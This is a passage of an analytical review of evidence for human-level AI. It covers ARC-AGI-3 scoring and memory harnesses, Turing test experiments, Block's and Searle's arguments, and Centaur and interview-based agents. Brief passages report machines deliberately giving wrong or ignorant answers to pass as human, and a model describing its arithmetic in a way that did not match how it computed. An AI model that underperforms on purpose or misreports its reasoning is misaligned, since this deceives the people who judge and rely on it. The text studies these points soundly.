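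In April ARC Prize made the scoring slightly more lenient by changing the baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raising the cap on each level from 100 to 115 per cent. It changed the baseline because a lucky early choice could make the second-best score almost impossible to match. The leading models still scored below 1 per cent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave Claude Opus 4.6's launch score as 0.25 per cent. Under the new scoring, the model rose to 0.5 per cent and took the lead.

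Some of the human advantage on ARC-AGI-3 may have come from visual perception. *DiG-bench* (2026), another test of discovery in games, rebuilt the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings of text instead of pictures. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than the models. The text versions didn't match the originals exactly, because some of the original puzzles are spatial and can't be put into text, but the result suggests that low scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't reflect learning ability alone.

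### The problem of memory

At the launch, ARC Prize said, with good reason, that it would test models without specially built harnesses. In one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero unaided and 97.1 per cent with a harness that researchers at Duke University had designed around a few of the games. In another, it scored zero with and without the harness. The high score came from the researchers' ingenuity, which didn't transfer to the second game.

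But the basic set-up created a different problem, which OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described in July. Models such as GPT-5.6 Sol reason privately through a problem before they answer. The official software discarded this reasoning after each move, so Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. When the history became too long, the software also dropped the oldest moves.

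OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it generated a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and the public games are easier than the private ones. But the model itself had not changed, so much of its apparent inability to learn must have come from losing earlier information.

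### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra both ways on the 55 "semi-private" games, which it does not publish but has to send to the developer's servers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, gives these scores and costs (the costs are rounded here to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score with the standard harness (the model keeps only the notes it chooses) | Cost | Score with the Provider Adapter (the software also preserves its reasoning) | Cost |
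|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,100 | 98.4% | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,700 | 99.9% | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,300 | 98.4% | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,100 | 98.6% | $17,300 |

Astra did much better at higher reasoning effort with the standard harness, presumably because it had to work out the game again before each move, but effort hardly mattered with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none. If that setting really turns private reasoning off, the adapter's handling of the game's history must also help a lot.

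Astra was also efficient. According to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, Astra's maximum-effort run with the adapter used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. The human median includes only people who completed the level, so Astra was being compared with reasonably good players.

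Astra's efficiency is less impressive by other measures. The scoring rule counts moves but not the thinking between them. That run cost about $315 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $15 to $20. More importantly, the rule leaves out everything Astra learned before the test. Chollet's ratio would count any relevant training against Astra, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games that training contained.

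### Which score is fair?

The argument for using the 62.7 per cent score is that every model gets the same simple interface, so differences in scores reflect the models rather than the engineering around them. With that interface, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which exaggerated the progress because only Astra had the adapter. Outsiders also can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, which makes it harder to check what the adapter contributes.

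The argument for using the 99.9 per cent figure is that the human testers kept their memories. A person who forgot every thought after each move, apart from a few notes, would also play badly, but nobody would conclude that they were slow to learn. Unlike the Duke harness, the adapter was not designed around particular games. Outside developers can use the same features with OpenAI's models, so testing with the adapter is also closer to how customers use Astra.

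Both arguments are sound because the two scores suit different comparisons. The standard score is better for comparing Astra with earlier models tested in the same way. The adapter score is better for comparing it with people, and is the relevant one for the virtual human claim, because an employer would use the whole system. Anyone ranking models by their best performance would have to give each one a suitable harness. TNW reports that Nvidia built one with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, up from 30.2 per cent. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the harness was general and the games were private, since ARC Prize itself has released software that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves.

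ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. This is a sensible change to its launch policy, because it originally objected to harnesses that contained strategies for the games, and a harness can provide memory without containing them.

### What fell and what didn't

Astra, a language model, worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most players who succeeded. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of it, roughly as a thoughtful person would. Less than six months earlier, in the spring of 2026, it was reasonable to think that language models could not do this kind of task. ARC Prize's paper argued that their reasoning worked only in fields where they had enough knowledge and developers could give them exact feedback on their answers, and that highly efficient adaptation was "still well outside our reach".

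Practice may explain part of this result. OpenAI could have trained Astra on thousands of invented games without seeing the private ones, and ARC Prize admits that it can discount such preparation only "to the extent possible". But the private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so memorised solutions would not have been enough. Even the standard score shows that language models can explore, form a theory and act on it.

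The results are much weaker evidence of the ability to learn a job. The games have fixed rules, allow only a handful of actions and give a clear signal at the end of each level. Most take people a few minutes. A new claims handler has to spend months learning from colleagues who disagree and from cases whose outcomes may not be known until the following year. She also has to remember what she learns. The adapter retains Astra's reasoning throughout one game, but playing does not change the underlying network.

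If ARC-AGI-3 measured a general ability to learn, a huge rise in the score should come with improvements on other tests. Astra's results on those are mixed. When it came out, Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as Sol. Astra did better than Sol at long office projects but worse on a test weighted towards economically valuable tasks, at customer support for banks, and at reading long documents. Many of these tests depend on knowledge and reliability as well as learning, so scores on them could lag behind a real improvement in learning. The results still fit the warning in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a benchmark built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles.

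### Is "not proof of AGI" a retreat?

ARC Prize said on the day of the result that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, wrote that the foundation had made clear at the launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He explained that the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world.

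Some of the foundation's publicity had suggested otherwise. Its website said that "we can declare the arrival of AGI" when a system matches the learning efficiency of humans, which ARC Prize presented the games as a way to measure. The post about human testers began "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human" and called its data the "receipt" for the claim that AGI had not arrived. In April, Semafor published *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Readers could fairly have expected ARC Prize to announce AGI in September.

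ARC Prize's reasoning is sounder than the publicity. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Success on games that ordinary people can learn is therefore necessary for AGI but not sufficient, because a system that learns those games may not learn other skills as efficiently as people do. Months before Astra's result, the technical paper called the gap between current AI and human-level AGI a "moving target" that would require new versions of the test.

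Chollet had also told Fast Company that rapid improvement in the scores would represent real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize stood by this in September, when it called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization".

If success on the games can't prove that a system learns like a person, the early failures also proved less than the foundation implied, especially because the test software was erasing the models' reasoning. ARC Prize also deliberately looks for tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, so the low scores at each launch are partly a result of that search. They show that a gap exists, but not how much of human ability it covers.

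Chollet has long held that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard is principled, and he stated it before Astra existed, but it sets no point at which to stop looking for such tasks. It would be more convincing if ARC Prize produced the next one. The foundation does not appear to have released a fourth version of ARC-AGI, or ARC-AGI-3 scores for the newer models Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, which PYMNTS covered in November in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Until it publishes a new test that people pass and Astra fails, the case against calling Astra AGI has to come from other kinds of work.

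## Does behaving like a human show human-level intelligence?

People who call an AI system a virtual human are often thinking more about how it behaves than about its test scores. A system that jokes, apologises and asks how the holiday went seems like a colleague. In 1950, when no computer could hold a conversation, the mathematician Alan Turing argued that people should accept this kind of conversation as evidence of thought.

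### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to a judge, who tries to identify the woman. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the judge. Turing asked whether the judge would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version most researchers use today, the judge talks to a person and a machine, both claiming to be human, and has to pick the person.

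Typed answers kept looks and voices out of the contest, and the questions could touch on almost any subject. In Turing's example, the player declines to write a sonnet, finds a checkmate, and takes half a minute to add 34,957 to 70,764, then answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Later in the paper, Turing explained that a well-programmed machine would make mistakes on purpose because perfect arithmetic would give it away, so by his own account a player could do better by giving a wrong answer that seemed human.

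He also predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. This figure was only a forecast, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?*, but people often treat it as the pass mark.

Turing considered the objection that behaviour proves nothing about thought. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same standard would leave us unsure whether other people think, yet we usually keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He compared his game to an oral examination, which tests whether a pupil understands a subject or has only memorised it. If a machine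 could explain why its sonnet compared someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day, he doubted that Jefferson would call it an easy contrivance.

This is a good reply to anyone who would accept nothing as evidence of thought in a machine. But the same conversation may be weaker evidence about a machine than about a person because, as with chess and theorems, we know much less about what else a successful machine can do.

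### What happened when people played it

Language models passed the Turing test in 2025, according to Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) describes the experiment more fully and adds a longer version of it. For the original experiment they recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the person and why.

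Some models received only basic instructions, which explained the game and supplied recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The figures show how often judges picked the AI system as the human.

| System | Instructions | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | persona | not tested | 59% |
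| Llama 3.1 405B | persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | basic | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | basic | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a program from the 1960s | fixed rules | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | basic | 21% | not tested |

A system that judges couldn't tell from a person would score about 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 scored 73 per cent, meaning judges were wrong nearly three times out of four, so in a sense they could tell it apart from the people but mislabelled them. Jones and Bergen explain that a judge compares each player with their idea of how people and machines behave, and a model can fit that idea better than a real person. They add that the human players might have done as well if they, too, had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

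Judges tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing imagined they would, in only 12 per cent of games. They made small talk in 61 per cent and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. They most often gave the player's writing style as the reason for their verdict. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) also found that a statistical model could predict judges' choices between a person and GPT-4 or GPT-5 from linguistic features. In Jones and Bergen's games, some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who took ignorance as a sign of humanity, so a model would have to hide its knowledge to win.

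These results make the game a poor way to rank intelligence. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o with basic instructions, and in Jones and Bergen's earlier *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) it beat GPT-3.5 and several versions of GPT-4, although nobody considers it the more capable system. Some judges judged ELIZA to be the human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, but the only knowledge it added was some advice on how to behave.

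Jones and Bergen have a fair answer to the complaint about the persona. Every AI system needs some instructions, and a model without any would fail by identifying itself as an AI. Slang might help a model avoid detection, but to beat most of the real people it also had to converse convincingly, which ELIZA could not have done with any instructions. The persona therefore brought out an ability that GPT-4.5 already had, but only the ability to seem like a particular sort of person in a short chat. Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues have since cited success at the Turing test to argue for a much larger conclusion, that human-level general intelligence already exists.

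It also matters whether the system was built to pass the Turing test. *The flawed Turing test* describes a hypothetical AI that was designed to fight rats but unexpectedly passes. That would be much stronger evidence of intelligence than a pass by a program made for the test, because the designers had no reason to give a rat-fighting AI the ability to converse. Language models fall in between. OpenAI didn't develop GPT-4.5 to pass the test, but training a model to predict human writing is close to training it to imitate people.

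### Longer games and better-informed judges

Five minutes isn't long, and a judge who knows the subject, or the person, ought to be harder to fool.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finland because models train on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times, and too uncertain to count three times. The judges' worst mistake was taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They did this in 23 cases and were right in only two.

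ChatGPT 5.2 also wrote its own persona, after the researchers described the experiment and asked it for suitable instructions. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that the earlier models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. ChatGPT 5.2 apparently could work it out, at least when asked.

The Finnish games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes, but the questioning was less thorough than that suggests. Each participant had to answer someone else's questions while judging, and the average judge asked only about five. The software also gave the model the rough length of the human's answer. With only 36 games, the result doesn't establish that judges were merely guessing, because it is also compatible with a true success rate of about two-thirds.

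Wellyanto and colleagues gave a language model ten years of one researcher's private messages and tested whether friends and colleagues, acting as judges, could recognise the real researcher in conversations of up to ten minutes. Judges chose the model over a friend doing the same impression in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real researcher over the model in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, partly to stop judges from asking what they had given the researcher for a birthday, which a real colleague could ask at any time.

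Other versions of the test have exposed more weaknesses. Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, ran it among rock climbers. By Segersven and Henttonen's account, the model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used speech instead of text, human judges classified dialogues correctly about 73 per cent of the time, so judges may still be able to identify a machine by its voice.

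There is less evidence about expert judges. Jones and Bergen didn't recruit specialists in AI or psychology, but they found that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at spotting the AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have a bet on a much tougher contest, due to be settled by 2029. Under its rules, three judges each interview one machine and three people for two hours apiece.

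### What the reader adds

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for keywords in each message, cut the sentence up around them, exchanged "you" and "me", and put the pieces into a stock reply. It could answer "It seems that you hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you?", although it had no representation of hatred. If it found no keyword, it gave a generic reply such as "Please go on".

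Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can show almost no knowledge of the world and still seem sensible. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" makes sense of the reply by assuming that the therapist has a reason for asking, not that he knows nothing about boats. Weizenbaum later described how his secretary, who had watched him develop the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. This alarmed him, and, as Wellyanto and colleagues note, he objected when people treated ELIZA as a candidate for Turing's test.

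The linguist Emily Bender has turned this observation into an argument about language models. People understand one another by guessing what the speaker knows and intends, because words alone rarely convey enough. Readers can't easily stop doing this when a machine produces the words. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues therefore wrote that the coherence of a model's text is "in the eye of the beholder".

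Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated the point in 2020 with a thought experiment about a clever octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and eventually starts impersonating one of them. Its pleasantries are convincing because the person at the other end finds meaning in them. Then that person says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

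Today's language models would answer the question about the bear sensibly. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's claim that text alone can't supply meaning, because the models have read a great deal about bears, whereas the octopus had overheard only small talk. But it does suggest that a system can learn more useful behaviour from text than the story implies.

Bender's argument is most persuasive about conversation, where readers can mistake a vague reply for a wise one. *AI and its consequences for the written word* describes a similar temptation. The poet Esaias Tegnér held that what is dimly said is dimly thought, and readers of ChatGPT seem to infer from this that what is clearly said is clearly thought. That doesn't follow, though the thinking may still be clear. But readers' generosity can't explain every success, since it has no effect on whether a computer program runs. Work that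 doesn't depend on a sympathetic reader is therefore better evidence of what a model can do.

### Block's table of replies

The philosopher Ned Block argued in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) that even perfect conversation would not guarantee intelligence. He rejected the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, and defended psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

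Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour, all written in advance by programmers. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. Its replies might be witty and well informed, but all the wit came from the programmers, and Block thought the machine itself had the intelligence of a toaster.

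The table would be enormous. Suppose the judge sends four messages in five minutes, as in a typical game of Jones and Bergen's, and each is 100 characters long. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, which implies roughly 2^100, or 10^30, plausible messages of that length. The machine needs a reply to every possible sequence of four:

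entries ≈ (10^30)^4 = 10^120

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. An hour at the same pace would take 48 messages from the judge and about 10^1440 entries. These numbers are rough, and too low for a judge who types nonsense, a tactic that worked rather well on the language models.

Block expected the objection that no such machine could exist, but thought it missed his point because he was attacking a definition. If a machine could in principle converse perfectly without intelligence, then intelligence can't be defined as the ability to converse perfectly, whether or not anyone can build the machine.

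For real machines, though, the size of the table matters. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued that passing a long enough test is very strong evidence of intelligence if we assume only that the machine is small enough to exist. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion numerical settings, which at 16 bits each come to less than 10^13 bits. It can't contain a table with 10^120 entries, so it must work out most of its replies from patterns that cover many conversations.

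That rules out pure lookup, but a program can do more than look up answers and still be far from a mind like ours. A compact program could combine memorised phrases with shortcuts that usually work, as BERT did when it relied on the word "not". Behaviour alone won't always reveal this. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2015) argue in *A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence* that nobody can in practice determine a function's properties from its behaviour. Any finite transcript fits many different programs, which may respond differently to the next question.

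### Searle's Chinese Room

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to assemble strings of characters, which he passes back. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, since a computer running a program does exactly what he does in the room.

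The best-known response, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system, as a processor is only one part of a computer, so his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands nothing. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say this begs the question, because the memorised rules might amount to a second mind running on Searle's brain, and he wouldn't share its understanding.

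This dispute has gone on for more than four decades, but the virtual human claim doesn't depend on who is right. Searle stipulated that the room answers every question as well as a native speaker, so a company could use it to handle its Chinese correspondence. Some critics of AI believe that systems without understanding will fail in unfamiliar situations. They may be right, but they need evidence of such failures, and Searle's thought experiment can't provide it because it assumes the room never makes a mistake.

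Segersven and Henttonen think fluent conversation takes more competence than people recognize when they cite Searle and Block to dismiss the Turing test as a test of surface mimicry. In earlier studies, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns, so the model's success was a considerable achievement regardless of how much it understood.

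### Ability, process and experience

Suppose an AI system calms an angry customer as well as an experienced employee would. That is good evidence that it can do this sort of task, especially if it succeeds with many different customers. It is much weaker evidence that the system works through mental processes like a person's. Whether the system consciously feels sympathy is a separate question, which matters to how people should treat it but not to whether it can do the job.

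A model's account of its own reasoning can be misleading, too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The answer was correct, but the human-sounding explanation didn't match how the model had computed it.

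How a model adds may not matter to an employer who only needs the right total, but it matters when someone uses success on one task to predict success on another. People who can carry the one can usually add much longer numbers. The same prediction may fail for a model that used a different method. The models with potemkin understanding, for example, defined concepts correctly but failed to apply them. Researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents face the same risk.

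### When success misleads, and when failure does

Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a particular occasion, from competence, the underlying ability. Jean Piaget thought young babies didn't know that hidden objects still exist, because they don't reach for them. In later experiments, babies far too young to search for hidden toys looked longer at events in which a hidden object seemed to have vanished than at ordinary events. They may have known that hidden objects still exist before they could organise a search. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Melanie Mitchell, who regards AI as a kind of "alien intelligence", wants researchers to adapt methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals.

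Passing a test can overstate a model's competence. One standard test measures whether a child can recognise someone else's false belief. In a typical version, a girl reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn that she has never looked inside. The right answer is that she expects chocolate. GPT-3.5 got this right, which seemed to show that it could reason about what other people believe. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag in the story transparent, so that the girl could see the popcorn. The model still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate. GPT-3.5 is an old model and its failure is little evidence about current ones, but its success on the original story was just as convincing as their successes are now.

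A model's failure on a test can understate its competence. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models did much worse than people on some nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the doors holds are rusty". A reader has to match "holds" with "man" and "are" with "keys". Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind noticed that the people had received instructions and training first, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few examples before the test sentences, the models did better than the people had.

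The psychologist Chaz Firestone had called for this kind of correction in "Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons" (2020). He argued that a fair comparison puts people and machines under similar constraints, because a difference in their answers may come from how they see, what instructions they get or how much time they have. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf later described two forms of anthropocentric bias. Some critics overlook obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a confusing prompt or a limit on answer length. Others refuse to credit a model with an ability because it uses a different method from ours. Treating GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 as a measure of its ability would be a good example of the first bias, because the scores nearly tripled when OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning.

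Turing's game has the same bias. Turing conceded that a person who tried to pass for a machine would do very badly, and that machines might think in a way quite unlike ours. He therefore offered success as evidence of thought without treating failure as evidence against it. French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, agreed that a machine able to pass would be intelligent, but compared the test to one used by imaginary islanders who know no flying animals except seagulls. They accept that a machine can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, so a helicopter would fail their test.

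This doesn't justify blaming every failure of a model on the prompt. Lampinen's explanation is convincing because the models succeeded when he changed the conditions. Without such a demonstration, hidden competence is only a hypothesis. Hidden competence also has limited value to an employer, who needs to know how much help a system requires before it performs, and whether a new employee would have needed as much.

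## Can AI models stand in for people in experiments and surveys?

Some people use the term "virtual human" almost literally. In January 2020, Samsung's subsidiary STAR Labs presented NEON, a set of lifelike on-screen figures that it called "artificial humans". *Samsung's Neon artificial humans are eerily lifelike avatars* (Tom's Guide, 2020) quotes a promise that customers could soon subscribe to a NEON as a financial adviser, a health-care provider or a concierge. But *Samsung unveils NEON, the artificial human-cum-hype machine* (Matei, 2020) reports that the company had simulated the scenes in its promotional material. A financial adviser also needs specialist knowledge as well as a convincing face, and *Samsung's Neon avatars are designed to be AI companions* (TechRadar, 2020) reports an employee saying that the team needed outside experts to help make NEONs useful.

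Researchers have since built language models that imitate people for the more modest purpose of replacing human volunteers in surveys and experiments. Some of these models have impressive scores, but the scores measure different things. Suppose an insurance company wanted a program to imitate its claims clerks. The program might predict a clerk's next decision from her earlier ones, reproduce the share of claims that clerks approve, reproduce the ways in which one clerk differs from her colleagues, or assess claims itself. If clerks approve 80 per cent of claims, a program that reads none of them can still predict decisions correctly 80 per cent of the time by always predicting approval, or match the clerks' approval rate by approving 80 per cent of claims at random.

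### Centaur

Psychologists usually write a separate mathematical model for each kind of task, such as gambling or sorting objects into categories. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to replace these with a single model. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, and called the dataset Psych-101. They trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on it to predict the participants' choices. The training took about five days on one chip and added 0.15 per cent to the model's original number of parameters.

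To test Centaur, they held back a tenth of the participants and measured how much probability it gave to the choices those people had made:

NLL = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(the choice the person made), summed over T choices

Centaur had a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the psychologists' specialised models and 0.58 for the original Llama; lower is better. Since e^−0.44 is 0.64, Centaur typically gave the choice a participant made a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models and 56 per cent for Llama. It outperformed the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them.

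Centaur also did well on tasks outside its training data. Psych-101 includes a game in which players take spaceships to other planets to look for treasure, and Centaur predicted choices in a version with magic carpets better than both rival models. It also beat both when a third slot machine was added to a two-machine game, though its training had included other games with more than three machines. The tasks least like its training data were logic problems based on a law school admission test, because Psych-101 contains no studies of logical reasoning. Centaur gave people's answers to these problems a typical probability of only 19 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for Llama. Binz and colleagues had no specialised model to test against Centaur on these problems.

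*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), published in Nature, claims that its model, Centaur, can predict and simulate human behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language". Marcel Binz and his colleagues regard such a model as a first step towards a unified theory of the mind. Binz's institute, Helmholtz Munich, went further in the headline of its announcement, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

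### Does Centaur use the instructions?

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text Centaur received in the four tasks where it matched people best. In one version, they deleted the instructions but kept the record of what each participant had seen and done. In another, they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". In a third, they kept only the letters the participant had pressed.

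A model that obeyed the order to answer "J" would have predicted people very badly. Centaur still predicted them better than the specialised models on all four tasks, as it did with no instructions. With only the letters, it beat the specialised models on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. They were following up Xie and Zhu's *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, which had removed crucial information from the instructions and found a similar result.

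Centaur did significantly worse with every altered text than with the original, so it was making some use of what Liu and Ding removed. The instruction to answer "J" is also a weaker test than it seems, because Centaur was trained to predict what a participant would do, and the record showed that participants did not press J every time. A person asked to predict a participant's next choice would have ignored the instruction too. The result with only the letters is more damaging, because it shows that a model can sometimes beat the psychologists' models without any information about the task.

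Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's developers had not responded to questions about Liu and Ding's findings by publication. But their original paper addressed a related concern, that a model might predict each choice from the previous ones and still be unable to behave like a person on its own.

### Predicting a player and playing

Suppose a player uses one of two slot machines for 50 turns, notices that it has stopped paying, and uses the other for the next 50. A program that always predicts the player will repeat their last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 turns after the first, but if it plays by itself, it will never switch machines.

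Binz and colleagues therefore had Centaur play some games from start to finish, using its own earlier choices as the game history. They reported that in a slot-machine game called the horizon task, it earned about as much as people did and explored unfamiliar options to a similar extent.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur on a game in which one machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the two swapped after 50 turns. Centaur predicted a simulated player's choices better than Llama did, but it adapted less well than Llama when it played the game itself. In some runs it kept choosing the losing machine to the end.

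In the horizon task, people explore more when they have more turns left in which to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but Namazova and colleagues didn't find this pattern when Centaur played the task itself. Centaur also made far more errors than people do on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. In that test, the player has to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and then notice when the rule changes.

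Some of the disagreement over the horizon task may come from the choice of measures. Binz and colleagues looked at overall earnings and exploration, but not at the effect of the number of turns left, which the task was designed to reveal. A psychologist who used Centaur to try out a new version of the experiment could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur should not be called general, because the 160 experiments were different tasks for the participants but the same task for Centaur, which was to continue a story about somebody in an experiment. This objection is weaker than it seems, because everything a language model does could be described as continuing a text, and continuing the record of a chess game well takes some ability at chess. Whether Centaur has the abilities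 of the people in its stories depends on how well it performs in their place, and Namazova and colleagues found that it performs poorly.

### Agents based on interviews

Centaur learned from the choices of thousands of people, but other researchers have tried to imitate particular individuals. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer ask 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. They created an agent for each person by giving a language model the full interview transcript and telling it to imitate that person. The agents and the people then answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes.

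People do not always agree with themselves, so Park and colleagues asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later and used their consistency as the yardstick:

normalised accuracy = agent's agreement with the person ÷ person's agreement with their own earlier answers = 68.85% ÷ 81.25% ≈ 0.85

This adjustment is reasonable, because nobody could perfectly predict answers that partly depend on a person's mood that day. But the agents got only about 69 answers in 100 right, which readers could easily miss when they see "85 per cent accurate". Random guessing would have got 27. Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had an adjusted score of 0.71, or roughly 58 answers in 100, so the two-hour interview added about 11 correct answers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) also points out that the figure concerns recorded answers to questionnaires.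 It doesn't measure whether an agent could fool the person's friends in conversation.

In late 2026, Park and colleagues revised the paper and repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5. The interview-based agents matched 69.4 per cent of answers, hardly more than before, though the figures aren't exactly comparable because the researchers had dropped 27 questions that resembled ones in the interviews. Claude Opus 5.5 is far more capable than GPT-4o, the model in the earlier analysis, but this made little difference to how well it imitated people from their interviews. Adding a person's answers to other survey questions helped more, raising accuracy by about three points.

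The agents remained poor at predicting how people would behave in five games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. No version that relied on prompting did better than assuming everyone would make the average choice. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour. They therefore have an interest in the results, though they reported this failure plainly.

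### Digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a language model given detailed information about one person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from politics to luxury goods, and compared people's answers with their twins'.

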